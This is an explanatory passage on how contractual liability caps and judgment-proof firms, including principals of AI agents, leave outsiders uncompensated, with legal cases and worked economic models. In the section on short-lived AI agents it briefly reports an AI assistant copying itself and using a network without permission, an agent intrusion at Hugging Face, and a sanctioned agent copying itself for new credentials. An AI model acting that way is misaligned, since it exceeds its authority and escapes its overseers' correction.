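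In January 2012, the federal court in New Orleans ruled that BP had to cover the compensation its contractors owed outsiders for oil from the well, even if the contractors had been grossly negligent. BP had argued that it should not have to pay for their gross negligence. The court refused to make BP cover the contractors' punitive damages or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, and Transocean later agreed to pay $1 billion in civil penalties. The court also held that fraud could void Halliburton's indemnity.

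After a trial, the court ruled in September 2014 that BP was 67% at fault, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3%. It upheld both indemnities, which left BP responsible for the contractors' 33% share of ordinary compensation for pollution from the well.

Victims could still receive compensation because the indemnities placed the cost on a company that could afford it. Within two months of the explosion, BP agreed to set up a $20 billion fund for claims, and by 2018 it put the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion. The Oil Pollution Act also made BP directly liable to victims without proof of fault, and an indemnity cannot transfer that liability.

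If a small company had operated the well and given the same indemnities, victims would have had to rely much more on direct claims against Transocean and Halliburton. Many businesses had no such claims, because in 2011 the same court applied an old maritime rule that people who suffer only financial loss usually cannot sue for negligence, although it made an exception for commercial fishermen.

### Purely financial losses

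Courts apply a similar limit to accidents on land, known as the economic loss rule. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's workers negligently cut the power cable to a steel factory. The Court of Appeal in London awarded the factory £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It refused a further £1,767 for metal the factory could not process while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to the factory's own property.

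Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* reports that the Taskforce's draft statement applies essentially the same negligence analysis to physical and financial loss. However, English courts readily find a duty not to damage a stranger's property. For purely financial loss, they usually require the defendant to have taken on some responsibility towards the victim, as a professional adviser does towards a client.

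Suppose a caterer rents space in the cold store, which closes for a month after a leak. None of the food spoils, but the caterer loses 200,000 in profits. It can sue the operator for breach of their storage contract, but it probably can't sue the contractor, because it has no contract with the contractor and probably no negligence claim. If nobody else has a claim, the caterer collects 140,000 with the cap and 200,000 without it. A café across the road that loses customers because of the closure normally has no claim against anyone, so the cap does not affect it.

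This matters for AI agents because much of the harm they do is financial. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that legal discussion concentrates on physical harm, though such cases are only a small fraction of AI applications. When an AI agent places a wrong order or misprices a product, the people affected may be able to recover their losses only through a series of contracts, each with its own cap.

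### Which AI agent caused the harm?

Even victims with property damage may be unable to show whose AI agent was responsible. Suppose the contractor's AI agent controls the refrigeration while another company's AI agent monitors the pipes. To win a negligence claim, the neighbours normally have to prove that the leak probably would not have happened without the defendant's fault. If the leak is equally likely to be either company's fault, the neighbours cannot prove this against either one. With three companies, the probabilities might be 40%, 35% and 25%, and every claim would fail even though one of them must have caused the leak.

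The neighbours would be left with a claim against the operator, which is strictly liable but cannot pay. The operator may face the same problem of proof when it tries to recover money from its suppliers.

The Taskforce thinks English courts have ways to deal with missing or unclear evidence. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes several of them:

- **Missing records.** If a defendant should have kept records and did not, a court can judge the victim's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The Court of Appeal took this approach to an employer that had failed to measure noise on its ships. It could do the same to a developer that should have logged an AI system's inputs.
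- **Experiments.** Experts may be able to fill gaps in the evidence by testing the system.
- **Increased risk.** In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had developed a cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and science could not establish whose asbestos was to blame. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that the "black box" nature of AI might lead courts to adapt the usual test in a similar way.
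- **Material contribution.** A court can hold a party liable for contributing to a harm that several wrongdoers caused together. The Taskforce's example is two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, that negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push pollution above a threshold.

Material contribution applies when several parties each broke a duty of care and contributed to the same harm, so it would not help a third party much if one AI agent failed and the other worked properly. *Fairchild* might help, but the courts have treated it as an exception, and nobody yet knows whether they will extend it to AI.

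Gabison and Xian explain that when American courts cannot separate the causes of a harm, they tend to hold each responsible party liable for all of it, an approach called joint and several liability. The victim can then collect the full amount from the richest defendant, and any cap between the defendants affects only how they divide the payment among themselves. A court may also infer carelessness from the accident itself if a system is too complex or opaque for anyone to explain what went wrong.

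Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Herbosch argues that tort law can adapt, because courts already handle similar uncertainty in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might have failed to recover even with proper treatment. *Acting with AI* (2026) is less optimistic, because a developer cannot predict which false output a model will produce and a user cannot predict every step an AI agent will take. Showing that some harm was foreseeable may establish a duty of care, but it does not determine how to divide fault between the developer and the user. The paper proposes using interaction logs as the main evidence, which would help only if the victim can obtain them.

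When many AI agents work together, there may be no single culprit. According to *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), anyone tracing responsibility would more likely have to settle for a compromise, based on a reasonable assessment of what the agents implicitly intended. The paper adds that tracing a failure to its source is still possible if the parties record in enough detail what each agent has promised to do. A contract between AI agents could contain both such a record and a liability cap, so it might help a victim prove fault while limiting what an insolvent defendant can recover from the other party.

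### Recovery from a fixed fund

Some contracts allow claims only against a particular fund, such as a reserve account. The operator then depends on what is in the account when it makes its claim, whereas an ordinary cap of 40,000 leaves all of the contractor's assets available to pay that sum.

Suppose each operator has 100,000 of its own, and the contractor keeps 200,000 in reserve for all its customers and owes them nothing beyond that. If only one cold store leaks, its operator can recover the full 200,000, so the neighbours collect 300,000, which is more than they would under the 40,000 cap. But if a faulty update makes ten cold stores leak at once, and each operator faces a claim of 1,000,000, the reserve provides only 20,000 per operator, and the neighbours of each store collect 120,000.

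A reserve that is adequate for isolated accidents can run out when many customers have losses at the same time. This is a particular risk with AI agents because many customers may use copies of the same system, and one defective update can affect them all at once, as in the CrowdStrike failure.

A contractual cap does not stop a victim who can sue the contractor directly from claiming against all its assets. But a limit set by statute can bind victims too. For example, an American law of 1851 sometimes lets shipowners limit their liability to the ship's value after an accident plus the payment due for the voyage. Transocean tried to use this law to limit its liability for the Deepwater Horizon disaster to about $27 million, but the court refused.

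### Caps along a chain

The contractor may not run the refrigeration itself. Its AI agent could hire a second company's AI agent to control the valves, and that agent could use a model from a third company. Gabison and Xian describe systems in which one AI agent, called an orchestrator, divides a job among others and deals with the human user on their behalf.

Suppose the contractor is now a small firm with only 5,000 in assets. It pays a wealthy subcontractor 10,000 a year to control the valves, and their contract caps the subcontractor's liability at the same amount. The subcontractor's mistake causes the leak, and the contractor is responsible to the operator for the subcontractor's work. As before, the neighbours can sue only the operator.

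| Cap on what the contractor owes the operator | Cap on what the subcontractor owes the contractor | Neighbours collect |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| None | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| 40,000 | None | 140,000 |
| None | None | 1,000,000 |

With both caps, the contractor owes the operator 40,000 but has only its own 5,000 and the subcontractor's 10,000. Removing the operator's cap alone makes no difference, because the contractor still has only 15,000. Removing the subcontractor's cap alone adds only 25,000, because the contractor then recovers no more than the 40,000 it owes. The neighbours receive full compensation only if neither contract has a cap.

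The operator's AI agent could therefore negotiate unlimited liability from the contractor and still leave the neighbours almost unprotected. To know what that promise was worth, the agent would have to find out how much money the contractor had and what terms its subcontracts contained. Caps based on fees also tend to shrink along the chain, because each firm usually pays its supplier only part of what it charges its customer.

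Victims could bypass the chain of contracts by suing the company at the far end directly, but that may be difficult. Whittaker summarizes the Taskforce's view that a careless user of AI and the developer of an application built for a narrow purpose are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. If that developer is the richest company in the chain, victims may have no direct claim against it and may be able to reach its money only through the contracts, which heavily cap the amount.

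### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left open

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on July 7, 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement concludes that existing English law can deal with AI harms. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* reported that, according to the draft, contract is often the only basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. The final statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive.

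The statement does not cover how AI agents form contracts, so it does not address whether a cap agreed between two AI agents is valid. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the statement also leaves open how a prior agreement about risk affects negligence claims involving several AI agents. The paper adds that AI agents' combined behaviour can cause harm in ways that no contract between their principals covers. Outsiders can rely only on the general law unless such a contract deals with harm to them.

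Older construction cases suggest that whether a contract's allocation of risk can defeat a victim's negligence claim may depend on how closely the victim was connected to the contracts. In *Norwich City Council v Harvey* (1989), a subcontractor's employee negligently set fire to a swimming pool complex. The council that owned it had no contract with the subcontractor, but its contract with the main builder put the risk of fire on the council. The Court of Appeal held that the subcontractor therefore owed the council no duty of care over the fire, so the council's negligence claim failed.

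The cold store's neighbours have not accepted any such risk, so this reasoning should not affect them. The caterer's position is less certain, because its AI agent may have accepted storage terms that put the risk of refrigeration failure on customers. If so, the contractor could argue that it owed the caterer no duty, even for spoiled food, and the caterer might lose a direct claim because of a term that none of its staff had read.

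## Why a party that cannot pay takes too little care

If a leak costs its neighbours 1,000,000, an operator with only 100,000 can pay for at most a tenth of the damage. Its lack of money also makes a leak more likely, because the operator has little reason to prevent a loss that will mostly fall on other people. This is true even without a contract or a liability cap.

*The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers 1983) analysed this effect for injurers who care only about their average costs and cannot get liability insurance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) credits Summers with the point and extends it to injurers who dislike risk and can insure. Most later work starts from Shavell's model.

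### Shavell's model

The model starts from the total cost of accidents, *x* + *p(x)h*, where *x* is the level of care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm. The efficient level of care minimizes this total. The model also includes the injurer's assets, *y*, which are less than *h*. Victims can do nothing to prevent the harm, and each extra unit of care lowers the probability of an accident by less than the one before.

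A strictly liable injurer never pays more than *y*, so one who cares only about average costs minimises

*x* + *p(x)y*.

Because the injurer's assets (*y*) are smaller than the harm (*h*), extra care reduces the injurer's expected payment by less than it reduces the expected harm, so the injurer takes too little care. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 treats it as a liability of $30,000.

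For example, suppose the probability of the accident is 100/(*x* + 1,000), where *x* is the number of dollars the injurer spends on care. The probability is 10% with no care and falls as the injurer spends more.

| Injurer's assets | Care under strict liability | Resulting chance of an accident | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | 10% | $0 |
| $20,000 | $414 | 7.1% | $414 |
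| $30,000 | $732 | 5.8% | $2,162 |
| $60,000 | $1,449 | 4.1% | $2,162 |
| $100,000 | $2,162 | 3.2% | $2,162 |

The efficient amount to spend on care is $2,162. Under strict liability, only an injurer who can pay the full $100,000 spends that much. An injurer with $30,000 spends about a third of that amount, and one with $10,000 or less spends nothing. Shavell proves more generally that injurers with very few assets take no care, and that above that point care rises with assets.

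A negligence rule works better than strict liability in this example because an injurer who takes due care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Taking due care costs $2,162, which is cheaper for an injurer with more than $25,000 than taking less care and risking everything they own. For an injurer with less than $25,000, taking less care is cheaper, so they take the same care as they would under strict liability.

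### What the cold-store operator would do

Suppose the operator runs its own refrigeration and can buy the precaution for 8,000. The precaution cuts the chance of a leak from 2% to 1%, so on average it saves the operator 1% of what it stands to lose. An operator with assets of at least 1,000,000 saves 10,000, so it will buy the precaution. An operator with 100,000 saves only 1,000 and will not. The saving equals the cost when the operator has 800,000, since 1% of 800,000 is 8,000. An operator with 900,000 would therefore still take the precaution, even though it could not compensate the neighbours in full.

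If the operator were liable only for negligence, and courts treated the precaution as due care, taking it would remove an expected liability of 2% of the operator's assets a year. The asset level above which the precaution is worth taking would fall to 400,000. An operator with 100,000 would still not take it, because its expected liability would be only 2,000 a year.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that this advantage depends on how courts treat causation. Half of the leaks would happen even with the precaution. If the operator can show which ones, it has to pay only for the others, so its carelessness puts 1% of its assets at risk instead of 2%. The threshold then rises back to 800,000, and negligence does no better than strict liability.

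Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong signs that injurers who cannot pay take too little care. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, adds that large firms can be judgment-proof too, but only for very large disasters.

### Too much risky activity and too little insurance

An injurer that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes may also run a business that ought to close. With the precaution, the cold store costs society 18,000 a year in care and expected harm, so it is worth running only if it earns more than that before those costs. The operator with 100,000 in assets skips the precaution and expects to lose only 2,000 a year to liability, so it will stay open as long as the store earns more than that. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million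 in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of harm.

A negligence rule encourages too much activity even among rich injurers. A rich operator that buys the precaution owes nothing if a leak still happens, so it will run a store that earns just over 8,000.

Liability insurance could make the operator face the full cost of leaks, but an operator with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the premium equalled the average yearly claim, an operator that skipped the precaution would pay 20,000 a year for full cover, to replace an expected loss of 2,000. The other 18,000 would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the neighbours. Similarly, if Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the injurer would never have borne.

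Shavell finds that an injurer who cares only about average costs and cannot pay in full never buys cover voluntarily. One who dislikes risk buys it only if their assets exceed a critical level. Those who buy it choose full cover and take efficient care if the insurer can see how careful they are and adjust the premium. The 8,000 precaution, for example, would reduce the operator's premium by 10,000. If the insurer cannot see how careful they are, the critical level is higher, and those who buy cover choose only partial cover and generally do not take efficient care. Compulsory insurance is also weaker when insurers cannot see how careful injurers are. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares it with rules that require injurers to own a minimum amount of assets.

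Households make a similar choice about health insurance. *Bankruptcy as Implicit Health Insurance* (Mahoney, 2015) used differences in how much property the law protects in bankruptcy to find that households with more wealth at risk were more likely to be insured. Unlike harm to strangers, medical bills are a household's own expense, but in both cases bankruptcy replaces some of the insurance people would otherwise buy.

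### When care and damages come from the same money

Shavell treats care as effort, such as watching the road, which doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. But many precautions cost money that victims could otherwise have claimed. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) shows that a strictly liable injurer who spends money on care may take too little or too much of it, and that wealthier injurers do not necessarily take more care.

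*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) shows that when an injurer cannot pay for all the harm, each dollar it spends on care leaves it one dollar less to lose if an accident happens. If the remaining chance of an accident is *p*, that dollar costs the injurer only 1 − *p* on average, and victims bear the rest by receiving less compensation.

The difference is tiny for the cold store. The operator would lose the 8,000 anyway in 1% of years, so the precaution costs it 7,920 on average, and the threshold falls from 800,000 to 792,000.

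The effect is larger when accidents are likely. Suppose an old cold store has a 60% chance of a leak that would do 1,000,000 of harm, and a repair costing 120,000 would lower that chance to 50%. The repair costs more than the 100,000 of expected harm it prevents, but an operator with assets of 1,000,000 would still buy it. Without the repair, its expected loss is 600,000. With the repair, it spends 120,000 and has a 50% chance of losing the remaining 880,000, for an expected total of 560,000. Any operator with between 600,000 and 1,080,000 gains from the repair. An operator with more than that does not gain, because it would have enough left after the repair to pay most or all of the neighbours' loss.

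Trout notes that such excessive care is unlikely to matter much for rare disasters. In the original cold store, the precaution leaves a 1% chance of a leak and prevents 10,000 of expected harm, and no operator would pay more than about 10,100 for it.

Economists have reached different conclusions about which liability rule works better when care costs money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability then leads to more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. Miceli and Segerson found that negligence still keeps care efficient at lower levels of wealth. The disagreement seems to come from causation. Miceli and Segerson make a careless injurer pay for every accident, whereas MacMinn, according to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, excludes accidents that care would not have prevented. The cold store gives both results:

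| Liability rule | Assets at which the operator buys the precaution |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, care takes only effort | 800,000 |
| Strict liability, care comes out of the same assets | 792,000 |
| Negligence, careless operator pays for every leak | 400,000 |
| Negligence, careless operator pays only for leaks the precaution would have prevented | 800,000 |

#### Care that makes accidents smaller

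Some precautions reduce the damage an accident does without making it less likely. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, show that an insolvent injurer has no reason to take any of them. If an accident will cost the injurer everything either way, reducing the harm from 240 to 120 saves them nothing.

Suppose an automatic valve costs 4,000 a year and reduces the harm from a leak from 1,000,000 to 500,000. If the chance of a leak is 2% a year, the valve prevents 10,000 of expected harm a year. An operator with 100,000 in assets gains nothing from it, because either leak would take everything it has. An operator with 600,000 could pay for the smaller leak in full, but it still does better without the valve. It expects to lose 12,000 a year without the valve and 14,000 with it, including the price. Only operators with more than 700,000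 will install it.

An injurer who can take both types of care may therefore spend nothing on limiting the damage and more than the efficient amount on preventing accidents. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that this can happen even when care does not reduce the injurer's assets. The principal of an AI agent can similarly test the agent to make mistakes rarer, or set a spending limit to make each mistake less costly. A principal with few assets may test the agent thoroughly but set the limit far too high.

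### Injurers whom nobody can find

Some injurers escape liability because suing them is not worth the cost. Miceli and Segerson add the cost of a trial to their model and assume that the injurer's own lawyers collect first. If a trial costs the operator and the neighbours 60,000 each, an operator with 100,000 has 40,000 left after paying its lawyers. The neighbours would spend more than they could recover, so they do not sue. An operator with up to 120,000 therefore has no reason to take any care.

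A rich injurer can escape too, if the victims cannot identify it or prove that it caused the harm. Economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms until Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separated them. A lack of assets limits how much an injurer pays, while a chance of escape reduces the expected payment in proportion. If victims succeed in holding a rich injurer liable with probability *a*, that injurer minimises

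*x* + *a p(x)h*.

In Shavell's basic model, paying for only some leaks has the same effect as a lack of assets. A rich operator that pays for 80% of its leaks has as much reason to buy the 8,000 precaution as an operator with 800,000 in assets that always pays what it can.

An operator that sometimes escapes liability and one that cannot pay in full respond differently to a precaution that makes accidents smaller. Suppose a rich operator escapes liability half the time, while another never escapes it but has only 500,000. Each expects to pay 10,000 a year for leaks. The valve costs 4,000 and would halve the rich operator's expected payments, saving it 5,000, so it installs the valve. The other operator would lose its entire 500,000 in a leak with or without the valve, so it does not install it.

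They also call for different remedies. If a rich injurer pays for only one accident in four, a court could restore its reason to take care by awarding damages of four times the harm. But higher damages would not change the behaviour of an operator that already expects to lose its entire 100,000.

An injurer may have both problems. An operator with 900,000 and a 15% chance of escaping liability would still buy the 8,000 precaution if it had only one of them. Together they reduce the precaution's expected saving to 7,650, so the operator would not buy it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the two problems can also offset each other when an injurer would otherwise take too much care. In the old cold store, an operator with 1,000,000 would stop paying for the wasteful repair if it had more than a 25% chance of escaping liability.

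### Short-lived AI agents

People harmed by an AI agent need to find its principal to be compensated. The neighbours of a cold store can see who runs the building, but people harmed online by an AI agent may have much less information to identify its principal, especially if the agent existed for only a few minutes.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that lets an AI assistant improve its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, investigators want to know who used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues argue that because everyone who uses AI agents risks liability, they would, other things equal, prefer the agents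 to be hard to trace.

People also have legitimate reasons to want privacy. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes an identity system for AI agents in China, notes that a small business may not want to reveal its legal identity to every platform and counterparty its AI agent deals with.

The evidence needed to trace an AI agent often exists but is split between two parties. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the victim can see what the agent did, while the company that supplied it holds logs linking its actions to an account. The supplier may have many sessions running at once and no efficient way to match a victim's report to one of them. When an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the supplier. The connection emerged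 only when the two companies' separate investigations came together. Human attackers are hard to trace for the same reason, but AI agents act faster and can cause harm that no operator intended.

Shutting down an AI agent may not stop the harm either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an AI agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials. It compares this to setting up a "phoenix company", which carries on a failed business without its debts.

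Better records would help victims find a principal, but would not give the principal the money to pay them. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It could act only by using a digital certificate, so victims could trace its actions to the owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The company could also lose its own money in a lawsuit, and they expect this to make the AI systems running it more careful. But the company can lose no more than it owns, which limits that incentive. An A-corp with assets of 100,000 would have no more reason than the cold-store operator to buy the precaution that costs 8,000.

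## Why contracting parties gain by placing liability where it cannot be collected

An operator with few assets takes too little care even when it acts alone. Once it hires a contractor, the two firms can decide by contract which one bears a loss. This decision would not affect their victims if both firms could pay for any harm they do, but if one cannot pay, the two can save money by assigning the loss to that firm.

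### When both parties can pay

If the cold-store operator had 2,000,000 instead of 100,000, the neighbours would collect their 1,000,000 from it after a leak. Without a cap, the operator would recover that sum from the contractor, so the contractor would buy the 8,000 precaution, which cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. Care and leaks together would then cost an average of 18,000 a year instead of 20,000.

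With a cap of 40,000, the operator would bear 960,000 of the loss. The precaution would save the contractor only 400 a year, so the contractor would not take it unprompted. But it would save the operator 9,600, so the operator would pay the contractor 8,000 to take it. If the operator could not check that the contractor had taken the precaution, it would do better to refuse the cap, because the two firms together lose 2,000 a year without the precaution. The neighbours receive full compensation in every case. The cap only moves money between the two firms, and the fee adjusts to match.

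Under what economists call the equivalence principle, the total penalty for an accident affects how much care people take, but how a court or regulator divides it between contracting parties does not, because the parties can undo that division in their contract.

*The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) gives an early version of this argument. A company employs someone to manage an environmental risk, and a regulator can fine either of them after an accident. The company has to pay enough to keep the employee in the job, so the wage covers the employee's expected fines. If the regulator fines the company instead, the company can tie the wage to how careful the employee is. The two fines are perfect substitutes as long as the company can observe the employee's care and the wage can depend on both that care and the company's output.

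Segerson and Tietenberg add that if the employee dislikes risk and the company does not, fining the company is better because the company can more easily bear the risk. Likewise, a cap between two solvent firms can be harmless because it may leave the risk with the firm that dislikes it less.

### When one party cannot pay

*Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) traces the equivalence principle to an assumption about solvency. In the standard model, an owner hires someone to prevent accidents and must leave that person enough money to pay any penalty. The owner therefore bears the whole penalty in practice, whichever of them it is imposed on.

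Pommey's model drops this requirement. The owner cannot observe the hired party's effort, so their contract can only base payment on whether an accident occurs during the period, usually with a deduction if one does. A regulator sets a total penalty *F*, no larger than the harm, and charges a share *α* of it to the hired party and the rest to the owner. Nobody knows how much money the hired party has until the end. If it has too little to pay its share, the regulator collects less than it charged, and the owner loses nothing from the shortfall.

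Let *c* be the amount the regulator can expect to collect from the hired party. After an accident, the pair expects to pay

*c* + (1 − *α*)*F*,

which is less than *F* whenever the hired party might be unable to pay its share. Suppose the penalty is 100,000 and the hired party's wealth is equally likely to be any amount up to 200,000.

| Share charged to the hired party | Pair's expected payment after an accident |
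|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| Half | 93,750 |
| All | 75,000 |

The hired party responds to the size of its punishment, regardless of who imposes it. The owner can add its own deduction, so it can still induce as much care as it wants. However, it wants less care because accidents now cost the pair less. Pommey finds that care falls as the hired party's share of the penalty rises, except in a middle range, where it stays constant. A regulator who wants to minimize accidents should therefore charge the owner the whole penalty and set it equal to the harm.

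This rule has limits, because a penalty that falls entirely on the owner may make the business unprofitable, and the owner may be too poor to pay it. In that case, Pommey notes, charging the hired party as well could bring in more money. The cold store is an example, because the hiring firm there is the poor one. The choice of whom to charge therefore depends on which party has money, whatever its role in the contract.

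The level of care also depends on bargaining power. In the basic model, the owner dictates the contract. Care increases as the hired party gains power, and it reaches the efficient level when the two are equally strong. A hired party with more power than the owner may take too much care if the contract cannot reward it after an accident, because it then has to collect its gains as a bonus for avoiding one. Pommey finds that if the contract can reward the hired party after an accident and that party has all the power, care is efficient and the division of the penalty no longer matters. This solution assumes that the reward is large enough to cover the hired party's share of the penalty, so the regulator can collect the full amount.

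### Partners who choose where the profit goes

Pommey also considers two partners who both have to take care. They share a profit, and their contract can divide it differently depending on whether an accident happens.

Suppose the penalty for an accident is 1,000,000 and two partners have a profit of 1,500,000 to divide. Each partner also has its own wealth, equally likely to be any amount up to 400,000, which averages 200,000. The regulator charges 10% of the penalty to partner A and 90% to partner B. If the contract gives A the whole profit, A pays its full 100,000, but B owes 900,000 and can pay only its own wealth, 200,000 on average. The partnership then loses an average of 300,000 instead of 1,000,000, and both partners have less reason to prevent the accident.

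If the regulator charges each partner half, this trick saves less. The partner holding the profit pays 500,000 and the other pays 200,000 on average, for a total of 700,000. Pommey concludes that equally wealthy partners should split the liability equally, and that a wealthier partner should bear somewhat more. If A has 300,000 on average and B has 100,000, the best split is 60% to A and 40% to B. The partners then pay 700,000 on average whichever of them holds the profit, so they gain nothing by shifting it.

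This exact formula assumes that care is equally costly to both partners. The partners also do not always hide the profit. When the possible harm is small, they may do better to pay the penalty in full and divide the profit so that both are encouraged to be careful.

A liability cap works much like the partners' contract. After a leak, the neighbours can sue the firm, but the cap limits how much the firm can recover from the contractor.

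### What the two firms gain from the cap

The operator in the original example has only 100,000, and the neighbours can sue only the operator. Without a cap, the contractor ends up paying for every leak, so it buys the precaution. With a cap of 40,000, the contractor doesn't buy the precaution, because doing so would save it only 400 a year. The operator has no reason to buy it either, because it would save the operator only 1,000.

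| Expected yearly cost | No cap | Cap of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 18,000 | 800 |
| Operator | 0 | 2,000 |
| Both firms together | 18,000 | 2,800 |
| Neighbours | 0 | 17,200 |
| Everyone | 18,000 | 20,000 |

The cap saves the two firms 15,200 a year and costs the neighbours 17,200. The difference of 2,000 is a loss to society, because the firms no longer spend 8,000 to prevent 10,000 of expected harm.

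If the fee stayed the same, the cap would leave the operator 2,000 worse off, but the contractor can compensate it by charging less. Suppose the contractor would charge 49,600 without the cap and offers to charge 40,000 with it. The operator saves 9,600 in fees and takes on 2,000 of expected losses, so it gains 7,600. The contractor gives up 9,600 in fees and saves 17,200 on care and claims, so it also gains 7,600.

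The contractor would need an extra 17,200 a year to offer unlimited liability, which is worth only 2,000 to the operator. Competent negotiators on both sides would therefore want the cap, even if neither had considered the neighbours. The contractor's negotiator would want to limit its risk, and the operator's would want a cheaper service.

The two firms would do even better with no liability between them at all, which would save them another 800 a year. Higher caps reduce their gain:

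| Cap | Does the contractor buy the precaution? | Cost to both firms | Cost to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| 40,000 | No | 2,800 | 17,200 |
| 500,000 | No | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| 850,000 | Yes | 17,500 | 500 |
| 900,000 or more | Yes | 18,000 | 0 |

The gain also shrinks as the operator gets richer. When the operator has assets of 500,000, the 40,000 cap saves the firms 7,200 a year. If they cannot write the precaution into their contract, the saving disappears once the operator's assets reach 860,000, and a richer operator would want the contractor to have more at stake. This suggests a test of whether real caps shift losses to outsiders or only share risk. If firms use caps to shift losses, caps would be lower where the customer has fewer assets, other things equal.

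This result depends on the neighbours' difficulty in suing the contractor. If they could prove carelessness after at least 40% of leaks, and courts then made the contractor pay for the whole loss, it would buy the precaution despite the cap, because a careful contractor would owe them nothing.

### Keeping assets out of victims' reach

A firm can also make itself unable to pay by borrowing against its assets. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) gives the example of New York, where accidents involving taxis and hired cars rose by 41% in the 1990s and many victims who won in court could not collect. A taxi owner's main asset was the medallion, a licence worth about $275,000, and many owners had borrowed so heavily against theirs that little of the value was left for other claimants. An earlier draft (Che and Spier, 2005) describes a man permanently disabled in a 1992 accident.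 A jury awarded him $3.2 million, and he settled for $132,000.

In their model, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and the business earns another $200. There is a 10% chance of an accident that costs a victim $1,000. If the medallion secures the loan, the lender is certain of repayment and charges no interest. After an accident, the lender takes the medallion and the victim gets $200. If the victim ranked ahead of the lender, the victim would get all $500, and the lender would charge about 11% interest to cover the risk. On average, securing the loan makes the owner $30 richer and the victim $30 poorer. As with the cap, two parties make a deal before any accident, and the owner gains some of what the victim loses through the price.

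For a fixed loan, secured debt takes money from victims but makes accidents less likely. Suppose the chance of an accident is 20% unless the owner makes an effort worth $18, which lowers it to 10%. With a secured loan, the owner has $200 to lose, so the effort cuts the expected loss by $20 and is worthwhile. If victims are paid before the lender, the lender charges more interest, which leaves the owner only $167 to lose. The effort then cuts the expected loss by less than $17 and is not worthwhile.

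But the owner can borrow more than the $300 the business needs. By borrowing $500 against both the medallion and the future earnings, and taking out the spare $200 immediately, the owner leaves nothing for a victim and has no reason to take care. Che and Spier propose letting lenders rank ahead of victims only up to a set limit, ideally $300. Ranking victims ahead of lenders for the whole loan would also stop the excess borrowing, but it would raise interest and so weaken the owner's care. Making lenders liable for the harm would raise interest further.

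Courts cannot solve the problem by raising damages either. In a variation from the 2005 draft, an owner with $200 in assets causes either $10 or $1,000 of harm and can spend $18 of effort to make the larger harm 10 percentage points less likely. The owner keeps $190 after the smaller harm and nothing after the larger, so the effort is worth 10% of $190, or $19. If courts triple the damages, the owner keeps only $170 after the smaller harm. The effort is then worth $17, which is less than it costs, so the owner stops making it.

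Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) argue in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that we should expect firms to use such methods. A company run for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it where victims could claim it. This also casts doubt on Beard's finding that a poor injurer may spend too much on care, because a company that could have paid the money to its shareholders gives up the full amount when it spends it on care.

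### Did hazardous work move to small firms?

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts that Kepone dust covered the factory floor and that both companies were illegally discharging the chemical into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth $32.

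Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern across the American economy, using data on small-firm entry for 1967 to 1980. They studied hazards such as carcinogens, which cause disease long after exposure and so give a company many chances to avoid paying in the meantime. According to van ’t Veld and colleagues, the results showed that after a sharp rise in potential liability, entry was much higher in industries that exposed workers more often to known or suspected carcinogens. Che and Spier report that Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large corporations contracting out risky work.

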